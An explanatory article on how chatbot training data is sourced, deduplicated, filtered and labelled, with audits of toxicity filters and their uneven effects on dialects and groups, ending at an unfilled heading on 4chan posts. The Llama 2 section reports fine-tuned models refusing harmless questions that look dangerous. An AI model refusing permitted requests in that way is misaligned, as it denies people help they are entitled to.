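# How chatbot developers source, filter and label their training data

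## How a chatbot's training data is collected, filtered and labelled

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, short chunks that are usually a common word or part of a longer one. Its developer trains it in two broad steps. In pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. It picks up grammar, facts and style this way, but it is not yet a chatbot and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In fine-tuning, which many developers call post-training, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller, selected dataset that shows it how to answer.

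Developers differ mainly in where they get text, what they remove from it, and whom they pay for the written and graded answers that fine-tuning needs. Few publish enough for an outsider to follow those choices from start to finish, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of the institute's language model of that name and release the data, so their figures show how much each step removes.

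### From web page to training text

Chatbot developers get web pages through crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and copy them. Some developers run their own, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Most also download pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a free archive of them. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a monthly instalment that took two weeks to gather and holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. According to *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, anyone may use the archive for any purpose, including a commercial one.

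The owner of the health site can object through robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers not to copy certain parts of a site but can't block them. Ettinger and colleagues state that the institute's crawler, which collects academic PDFs, follows robots.txt and does not bypass paywalls. Anthropic states that ClaudeBot also follows it and does not enter password-protected pages. Adding a line to robots.txt does not remove copies that a crawler has already made.

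The crawler downloads web pages as code, with menus, cookie notices and advertisements around the text. An extraction program is then meant to keep only the main body. The choice of program affects how much text is left. *AICC* (2025) ran two extraction programs over the same Common Crawl pages and applied identical filters to the results, which left 372 billion tokens from one program and 317 billion from the other.

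Developers next filter the pages with rules that take little computing power. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. It removed pages whose addresses were on a list of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive, and then pages that were not in English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion. The last step would have removed a Spanish version of the wart page solely because of its language.

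Many of the remaining pages are copies. Three clinics may have pasted the same leaflet, each under its own header. Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes training and makes a model more likely to memorise passages and reproduce them word for word. Ettinger and colleagues did it in three passes:

- Exact copies made up 67% of the pool.
- Near-copies, such as the leaflet with a different header, made up 23% of what remained.
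- Passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents accounted for 14% of the remaining text.

About 9.7 billion documents were left. *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024, shrank by a similar proportion to Olmo 3's data, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, after deleting exact copies alone. Developers who combine ready-made collections have to look for duplicates across them as well as within each, because the collections can share a source. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes that three well-known ones, Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, all derive from Common Crawl.

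The wart page then goes through a quality filter, which is a rule or a classifier (a small model that scores each document) that keeps text resembling a chosen reference. Wikipedia is a common reference. The Olmo 3 team instead used explanations for lay readers and conversations with chatbots as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad ones. "Quality" here means likeness to the reference, so a truthful, useful page in an unusual style can score badly. The team sorted its documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and drew more heavily on the upper tiers. In the end, 3.15 billion web documents contributed to training, about one in 80 of those the team started with.

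A toxicity filter removes text that its makers judge hateful, abusive or sexual. Developers apply it at different stages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses a model to check for prohibited content before removing duplicates, whereas *AICC* applies lists of blocked words and web addresses after its quality rules.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

If the wart page passes all these steps, software splits it into tokens and mixes it with text from other sources. Web pages supplied 76% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04%. The team says building this base model takes over 90% of all the computing. For the larger of its two models, pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning took about nine.

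Fine-tuning usually starts with written answers. The developer pays people, called labellers, to write, rank or grade answers. A labeller gets a prompt such as "Should I see a doctor about this wart?" and writes a good reply. The model trains on many such pairs and learns to produce similar replies. A stronger model can write the replies instead, and much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning material is synthetic in this way.

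Developers next collect preference data. The model produces two or more answers to one prompt, and a labeller records which is better. Anthropic says its reviewers judge answers on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A developer can use these records to adjust the model directly, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. Alternatively, it can train a second model to predict the labellers' verdicts, then use reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. The second model can grade far more answers than any workforce could read, but it also reproduces the labellers' mistakes and tastes. For example, if labellers reward a confident tone when the medical facts are wrong, the chatbot learns to sound confident.

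### The six kinds of source

Provenance means where a piece of training data came from, who made it, and on what terms the developer obtained it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out six kinds of source for developers to report on the form that EU law requires. The relevant question about provenance depends on the kind of source.

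| Source | What it contains | What provenance means here |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Free collections that a third party compiled, including Common Crawl | Which collection and version, and which sites the compiler copied |
| Licensed data | Text that rightsholders or their agents supply under a commercial contract | Who granted the licence, and for what uses |
| Other private data | Non-public collections from brokers or other third parties, without such a licence | Who supplied it, and how the supplier came by it |
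| Own crawls | Pages that the developer's crawler copied | Which site, on what date, and what robots.txt said then |
| User data | Chats with the developer's AI, and material from its other services | Which service, and what the user agreed to |
| Synthetic data | Text that an AI model generated for training | Which model wrote it, and what that model had learned from |

Answers that a developer commissions from labellers and books that it scans itself fit none of the six categories, so the Commission's form puts both under "other".

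These kinds describe how text reaches the developer, and the same text can arrive in several ways. The wart page might come through Common Crawl, through the developer's own crawler, under a contract with the health site's publisher, or as a paraphrase by another model that was trained on it. The wording would be nearly the same each time, but the terms for using it would be quite different. Even a dataset that is free to download may contain text to which somebody else holds the rights. One answer is to collect only public-domain and openly licensed text, as in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte dataset.

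### Three kinds of filter, two kinds of error

Toxicity filters use word lists, classifiers or lists of blocked web addresses. All three can remove harmless text (a false positive) and let harmful text through (a false negative), but they make these mistakes on different text.

A word-list filter removes any sentence or page that contains a listed term. It is fast and anyone can inspect it, but it cannot distinguish a sexual health leaflet from pornography when both use the same words, and it misses abuse written in polite language.

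A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have marked as toxic or not, then scores whole passages. *The Common Pile*, for instance, uses two classifiers trained on online comments. Such classifiers can detect hostility that contains no slurs, but their errors are harder to predict. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The classifier that ships with Dolma, an open training corpus, flagged a sentence about scraping a little rough skin to examine the inside of a wart, while the other three filters passed it. All four passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

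A list of blocked addresses removes whole sites from the training data. It works well for sites with a single purpose, as most pornographic sites have. It fails on large forums, where harmless and vicious threads have to be kept or removed together. It also misses sites that are too new to be on the list.

The choice of filter therefore determines which harmful text is removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentions named people. Two word lists removed between 0.4% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the list and the group of people, and three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. The classifiers often flagged different sentences, and one flagged only 36% of those that another had flagged. Quality filters removed far more text but were poor at removing toxic text, which can resemble an encyclopedia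 when it is well written. One that used Wikipedia as its reference dropped 15% of sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

Harmful text also remains in corpora whose makers filtered for it. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) combined automatic searches with expert checks in *Beyond the pale* and concluded that Dolma probably still contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech, including direct calls for violence.

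### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 20,000 (0.2%) are toxic. A classifier that catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would remove 18,000 toxic documents and 99,800 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the removed documents would be toxic.

The result surprises people because both error rates look small. But 1% of a huge number is larger than 90% of a small one. If *t* is the toxic share of the collection, *r* the share of toxic documents that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

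toxic share of removals = *t* × *r* ÷ (*t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × *f*)

With the figures above this is 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.00998), or 15.3%.

The proportion of a filter's removals that are correct depends as much on how common toxic documents are in the data as on the classifier. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label a million Common Crawl pages. They estimated that 4.1% were toxic across five kinds of harm, but only 0.2% when counting just hate and violence. At 4.1%, the same classifier would remove 369,000 toxic documents and 95,900 harmless ones, so 79% of its removals would be toxic. If a filter targets only one rare kind of harm, most of its removals can be mistakes even when it looks accurate for all kinds combined.

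A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes fewer acceptable documents by mistake but leaves in more unwanted ones. In the table, the middle row is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Toxic caught | Harmless flagged | Toxic documents left in | Harmless documents removed | Toxic share of removals |
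|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 4% | 600 | 399,200 | 4.6% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 2,000 | 99,800 | 15.3% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 9,980 | 54.6% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one removes 1,400 more toxic documents but also 299,400 more harmless ones, or about 214 harmless documents for each toxic one. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one keeps 89,820 more harmless documents but also 6,000 more toxic ones. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and reducing both at once requires a better classifier.

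Real classifiers are often worse than the one in the example. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, on 491 web pages that experts had labelled. It caught 51% of the toxic pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The 80% overstates how precise it would be on the web, where toxic pages are a far smaller share of the total than in the test set. In an audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two annotators would have removed only 11.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged. That is close to the 15% in the example, but partly by luck, because the annotators were two student interns working with 500 sentences, and the sample deliberately favoured cases on which the filters disagreed.

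The 99,800 documents lost to false positives are about 1% of the collection, but whether that loss is acceptable depends on how it is spread. False positives can fall heavily on a small part of the collection and reduce coverage, which is the range of people, dialects, languages and subjects that the data still contains after filtering. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million documents come from one small community whose everyday words resemble the classifier's toxic examples, and a third of the false positives are among them. The filter then removes about 33,000 of the community's documents, or two-thirds, while the whole collection shrinks by only slightly more than 1%.

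## Google's C4 word list and later audits of toxicity filters

In 2019 Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English web pages for training a language model called T5. C4's toxicity filter was a single public word list, so outside researchers could later rebuild the corpus without the list and see which pages it had removed.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started from one month of Common Crawl text, from April 2019. Most of it was menus, error messages and repeated boilerplate, which they cleaned up with simple rules:

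- Keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and contain at least three words.
- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop pages that contain a curly bracket (usually a sign of program code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
- Keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that recurs.
- Drop pages that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English.
- Drop every page that contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

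The paper mentions offensive language, placeholder text and code as material unlikely to help with T5's tasks, such as translation and summarising. Its stated reason for the word list was therefore usefulness rather than safety.

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock image company that compiled it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In its notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock calls the contents subjective and says it chose them by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is reasonable for search suggestions, where leaving out "sex" does little harm because users can still type the word themselves. Google, however, used the same words to decide whether to include a page in its training data at all.

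### What the list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 at three levels of filtering.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every rule except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list (the final C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed about 8% of the pages that had survived the other rules, but those pages contained 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained. A single match was enough to remove a whole page, and longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, so the filter removed a disproportionate share of long documents.

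Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages the list removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. A single use of the word "sex" was enough to remove a page. Most of what the list removed was not pornography, though some of the other 69% may have been removed correctly, since a page about politics can also be hateful.

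The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The filter was most likely to remove pages with terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual". The researchers read a random sample of 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

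Removal rates differed most between dialects. Dodge and colleagues estimated which group's English each page most resembled, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data. The word list removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and the filter removes pages containing it whether the use is friendly or hostile. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop filtering web text with word lists.

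### What developers report about their filters

Few later filters are as easy to examine as Google's C4 word list. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted their methods of filtering for harm into eight approaches, with a separate group for reports that did not mention such filtering.

| Approach | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only established collections, such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
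| Document seeding | Starts from pages that people have recommended, such as links with three or more upvotes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | Keeps text that resembles a chosen reference | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a model scores as harmful | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
| Rules | Removes text that matches a word list or similar rule | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
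| Blocked addresses | Removes whole websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Has people choose websites or mark examples | BLOOM, LaMDA, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Relies on the team's own policy and assessment | Gemini, Llama 3, EXAONE 3.5 |
| Not mentioned | | Claude, GPT-4, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3, Nova, Mixtral, Jamba, Reka, Alpaca, Zephyr |

The last row includes models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Amazon and Mistral. It records only what Stranisci and Hardmeier found in the reports, so a company in that row may filter heavily without describing it. Two of the entries, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining data to filter. The newest models in the table date from 2024.

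Even developers that mention filtering often give little detail. Google's Gemini report, for example, says only that the team removes harmful content "based on our policies". Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have lost interest in filtering before training and now rely on safety measures applied afterwards. They also found few attempts to check whether a filter reduces the presence of vulnerable groups in the data. One exception was Dolma, whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

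### Toxicity filters and quality filters skew in opposite directions

In their test of seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured which groups each one affects most. They drew five samples of about 103,000 pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl archive, found the people named in them and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The samples contained an average of about 128,000 mentions of people each. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

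| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
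| Quality filter, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Most of the other toxicity filters also removed mentions of women at a higher rate. The quality filters removed far more text, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate. The one that used OpenWebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit, removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men.

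Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. On these figures, the C4 list would lower their share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. But the OpenWebText filter would also delete about 9,100 mentions of women from an average sample, compared with about 1,100 for the C4 list. A developer that worries only about its toxicity filter would therefore overlook the step that removes most of the text about both women and men.

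Part of the gap between women and men arises because the toxicity filters work as intended. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered sample. Other removals look accidental. The most frequent matches for the C4 list include "dick", so some of the men it removed may have been named Dick. The most frequent matches for Hatebase include "married to" and "of white", which suggests that it was deleting ordinary biographical text. The paper does not explain why the quality filters remove more men.

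In addition to that skew, the OpenWebText and Wikipedia quality filters made the data less safe. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a toxicity filter had flagged. Quality filters also respond to presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. For about 7% of them, this caused the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular training dataset, to accept text it would otherwise have excluded.

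The test covers only people with a Wikidata entry, who are disproportionately Western and male, and does not measure effects on private individuals or on groups mentioned in general terms. It also applied the C4 list sentence by sentence, whereas Google removed the whole page if it contained even one listed word. Google's rule would have removed everyone named on such a page, so the losses in C4 itself were probably larger than 4.2% and 2.3%.

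### African American English in newer corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied the dialect that C4's list had affected most, which they call African American Language. They searched for it in 12 open training corpora, using the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which they treated as a baseline because it keeps only educational text.

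They then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on about 235,000 documents in African American English and an equal number in White Mainstream English, the variety found on Wikipedia and in most newspapers. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English documents lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as their reference. The count of 13 shows only which variety each filter scored lower, and the number of documents removed would depend on the threshold a developer sets.

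Many of the documents classified as African American English may not be in that dialect. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, but in 23% of those where it was over 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rap artists' names, which a good quality filter should mark down. The test of the 16 filters used documents on which the classifier was at least 80% confident, so some of the apparent bias may be the correct rejection of spam. The same doubt applies to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported, since it relies on the same classifier.

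In a separate analysis that partly resolves that doubt, Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical features of African American English, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving". Filtering with C4's word list made all 17 rarer. Lists of artists' names contain none of these features, so the filter must have removed some genuine dialect along with the spam.

The text that remains in C4 is often a poor sample of how people speak. The native speakers found features of the dialect in some texts, but thought 51% of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by humans, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The word list also missed obscenities that writers had respelled or masked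 with asterisks.

Filters explain only part of this scarcity. When Deas and colleagues tested the 16 filters on different kinds of African American English, most scored transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and song lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, so a developer that relaxed its filters would still find little everyday speech to collect. Dodge and colleagues found a similar imbalance between countries. The United States hosted 51% of the C4 pages they sampled. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Pages may be hosted outside their authors' countries, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

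### The 2026 audit of filters before and after training

Developers can also filter a finished chatbot's prompts and replies with a separate model that blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues compared three of these output filters with four filters used before training, including the C4 list. The table gives the percentage of sentences each filter flagged among those mentioning cisgender people and among those mentioning transgender people.

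| Filter | Used | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | Before training | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase slur list | Before training | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | Before training | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | Before training | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | On prompts and replies | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | On prompts and replies | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | On prompts and replies | 43.6 | 68.3 |

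The rates are high because the researchers calculated them only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four pretraining filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 77% of the sentences in this set that mention transgender people, not 77% of everything written about them. Without rates for all sentences, the audit doesn't show how much text about each group a developer would lose.

The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but its figures do not support that. Among the pretraining filters, only the C4 list flagged transgender mentions more often. The Hatebase list flagged them less often, because it consists of slurs aimed at other groups and lacks the vocabulary used about transgender people. The two classifiers flagged the groups at nearly the same rate. The findings for women are similar. The C4 list flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and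 47% of those mentioning men, while Hatebase flagged 6% of each.

The three output filters tended to agree with the C4 list, and for two of them, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, the overall agreement was moderate. A developer that used the C4 list before training and one of these filters afterwards would therefore tend to suppress the same material twice. The overlap most likely comes from sexual content, which the word list targets and the output filters also cover.

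The most extreme result was for sentences mentioning people from Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The paper warns that such filtering could lead to geographical bias in models, but it does not explain the rates or show the sentences behind them. Rates this close to 100% could come from a batch of near-identical pages, such as pornographic listings that label performers by nationality. The paper describes no step for removing duplicates, and it calculates its margins of error as if every sentence were independent, which would make a few repetitive pages look like strong evidence. The figures are weak evidence of how filters treat Central Americans in general until someone checks the sentences.

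The audit also looked for harmful text that the filters had missed. Of about 257,000 sentences that all four pretraining filters had passed, each output filter flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Many of these involved privacy or intellectual property, which the pretraining filters are not designed to detect. But MD-Judge also flagged 2,948 cases of toxic or demeaning language, which most of the pretraining filters are meant to catch. All four missed an advertisement for webcam sex performers, even though the C4 list includes sexual terms.

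These counts are reliable only if the output filters flag the right text, but the audit's two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what those filters flagged. That is slightly more than the 88.5% they would have kept of the text flagged by pretraining filters. Their reasons for keeping text included that it contained practical information, expressed political opinions or represented a group.

The 88.5% is a weak estimate of how often filters are wrong. The sample favoured sentences on which the filters disagreed, which probably left out many of the clearest cases of harmful text, and the two students often disagreed about what to remove. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both kept most sentences, chance would have produced about 72% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect, was (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46. The students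 disagreed on about 75 of the 500 sentences and, if they removed text at similar rates, both removed only about 45. Some decisions to keep text were also generous. One advertisement for call girls was kept because a sex worker "could feel unrepresented" without it.

### Whether small losses matter at web scale

A developer could make a fairly strong case that filtering matters little for the named women in the Common Crawl test when a model is trained on trillions of tokens. A word list that lowers their share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2% leaves a model plenty to learn from, and the imbalance between men and women existed before any filter ran.

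The objection is much weaker for small groups, and C4 is a real case of the uneven losses in the earlier worked example. According to Deas and colleagues, C4's word list cut the number of pages in African American English from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The dialect had made up only 0.11% of the corpus before filtering. The 166,428 lost pages were only about one in 180 of those the list removed, so they barely affect the overall removal rate of 8%.

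Collecting more of the web would not correct the imbalance, because the same filter would remove a similar proportion of the pages in African American English. A corpus ten times larger would still contain about ten times as many of those pages after filtering, which might be enough for a model to learn the dialect if the number of examples matters rather than their share. Dodge and colleagues predict that models will perform poorly on text by and about the people whose pages are missing. None of these audits tested this prediction by training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text.

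## Meta's Llama 2 and the case for keeping toxic text

Meta cited the risk of losing text about minorities as a reason to filter less. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a family of language models that other developers could download and retrain. The models have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta states in the accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), that it excluded certain sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals and did no other filtering.

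Meta gives three reasons for keeping toxic text in Llama 2's training data. A model trained on hate speech can be more useful for classifying it. Heavy filtering can cause what Meta calls "accidental demographic erasure". Meta also says that a chatbot built on less filtered text needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour in fine-tuning. It warns developers to deploy the models only after significant safety training.

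Meta did not name its sources, so it is uncertain how unfiltered the text was. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the open corpus of that name, describes the provenance, quality filtering and removal of duplicates for Llama 2's training data as unknown. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first Llama model was trained partly on C4. If Meta used C4 again, Google had already filtered some of Llama 2's text with its word list.

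Meta measured how much toxic text it had kept by running the HateBERT classifier on a 10% sample. About 0.2% of English documents scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably underestimates the share of documents containing something toxic, because Meta scored each line separately and took the average. A page with five vicious lines and 45 harmless ones could score about 0.1. HateBERT can also be lenient. A version of it flagged almost nothing in the 2026 audit of filters. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so even 0.2% would be about 4 billion tokens if the toxic documents were of average length.

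### Fine-tuning instead of filtering

Meta relied on fine-tuning to stop the chat version from reproducing toxic text. Labellers first wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies, along with safe answers to them. After collecting a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning, using preference data from labellers who chose the safest of several replies. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, also tried to make the models produce unsafe replies, and Meta used their findings in further training.

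Fine-tuning reduced the share of toxic outputs from the 70-billion-parameter model from 24.6% to 0.01% on ToxiGen, a test built around statements about demographic groups. Meta speculates that its light filtering may explain why the base models did no better than rivals on this test. The comparison with Falcon, whose developers blocked whole websites, only weakly supports that idea. Falcon's smaller model scored 14.5%, but its larger one scored 23.4%, close to Llama 2.

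Fine-tuning also produces false positives, in which the model refuses to answer harmless questions. Meta found these refusals in only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. They were much more common among 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The rate rose as Meta added safety data. A word like "bomb" could therefore lead a fine-tuned model to refuse a harmless question, much as a listed word leads a filter to remove a harmless web page, although the refusal is easier to notice than the missing page.

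Of Meta's three reasons, the claim that unfiltered text makes safety training easier has the weakest published evidence. Meta says it observed this effect and cites earlier research, but it does not report a comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions of Llama 2.

### What Meta removed from later models

Stranisci and Hardmeier, in their survey of 55 technical reports, write that Llama 3's developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later. That would be a fair description of Llama 2, but it conflicts with Meta's own account of Llama 3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta lists filters that removed data from:

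- websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information;
- sites that ranked as harmful under its safety standards;
- sites known to contain adult material.

Meta also counted "dirty words", citing Google's work on C4, to find adult sites that its lists had missed. It filtered out unsafe content in other languages as well as English.

These filters target whole sites, so hateful threads on a general forum could have survived them. The list may be incomplete, since Meta introduces part of it with "among other mitigations". Meta doesn't say how much text the filters removed, and when describing its data cleaning, it doesn't repeat its argument that toxic text helps with safety training. It does say that safety work begins in pretraining, mainly through cleaning and filtering, which is a clear change from Llama 2.

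Even less is public about Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, reports that Meta stopped releasing model weights (the trained parameters) and did not disclose the training data or methods. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form required by EU law, describes the company's processing as "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings". It also mentions measures to keep out illegal content, though much abusive text is legal. In a separate post on safety, Meta describes protections that start with "filtering the data the model learns from". These statements show that Meta filters its data, but not whether it removes hateful or abusive text that is legal.

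### A controlled test of toxicity filters

Researchers can test a filter's effect by training otherwise similar models on filtered and unfiltered text. Some studies had done this by 2021, but Longpre and colleagues ran what they believed was the largest public one. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the data's age, sources and filters. For the toxicity tests on C4, they started with a version without Google's word-list filter, scored its pages with Perspective API, the toxicity scorer, and removed those above a threshold. For one model, they instead removed the *least* toxic pages, those scoring below 0.06.

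The researchers gave the models prompts likely to elicit toxic text and measured how often the models produced it. They also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic language and to answer questions. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Pages removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
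| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word on Google's list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | Not given |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Filtering made models worse at recognising toxic language, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The loss was small except at the strictest threshold, where it mainly affected difficult cases. The score on ToxiGen dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2, but on the hardest round of DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, it dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. Models do seem to need toxic text to recognise the hard examples, but it is too strong to say they need it to recognise toxic language in general. All the models had some exposure to it, because even the strictest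 filter kept pages with scores up to 0.3.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering might have declined because the model had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved the answers. Useful and offensive text also tend to appear in the same sources. In the Pile, an open corpus drawn from 22 sources, books contained unusually high levels of profanity and sexual content. A model trained without the books produced 6.2% less toxic output but was 2.7% worse at answering questions.

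On C4, Google's word list and the classifier at a 0.5 threshold removed similar amounts of text and hurt toxicity detection equally, but the classifier reduced toxic output by 35% and the list by only 26%. Quality filters raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, which fits the earlier finding that they keep much of what toxicity filters would remove.

If the only options were these filters and no filter, moderate filtering would look attractive. The 0.7 threshold cut toxic output by nearly a quarter and lowered each of the other two measures by less than 2%. Meta's decision makes sense if fine-tuning can remove toxic output more reliably and with less loss on those measures, which this experiment did not test. The experiment's figures are also approximate, because the researchers did not repeat their training runs. They also used Perspective API both to choose which pages to remove and to score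 the models' output, so a model could score well partly by avoiding the kinds of abuse that Perspective detects.

### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

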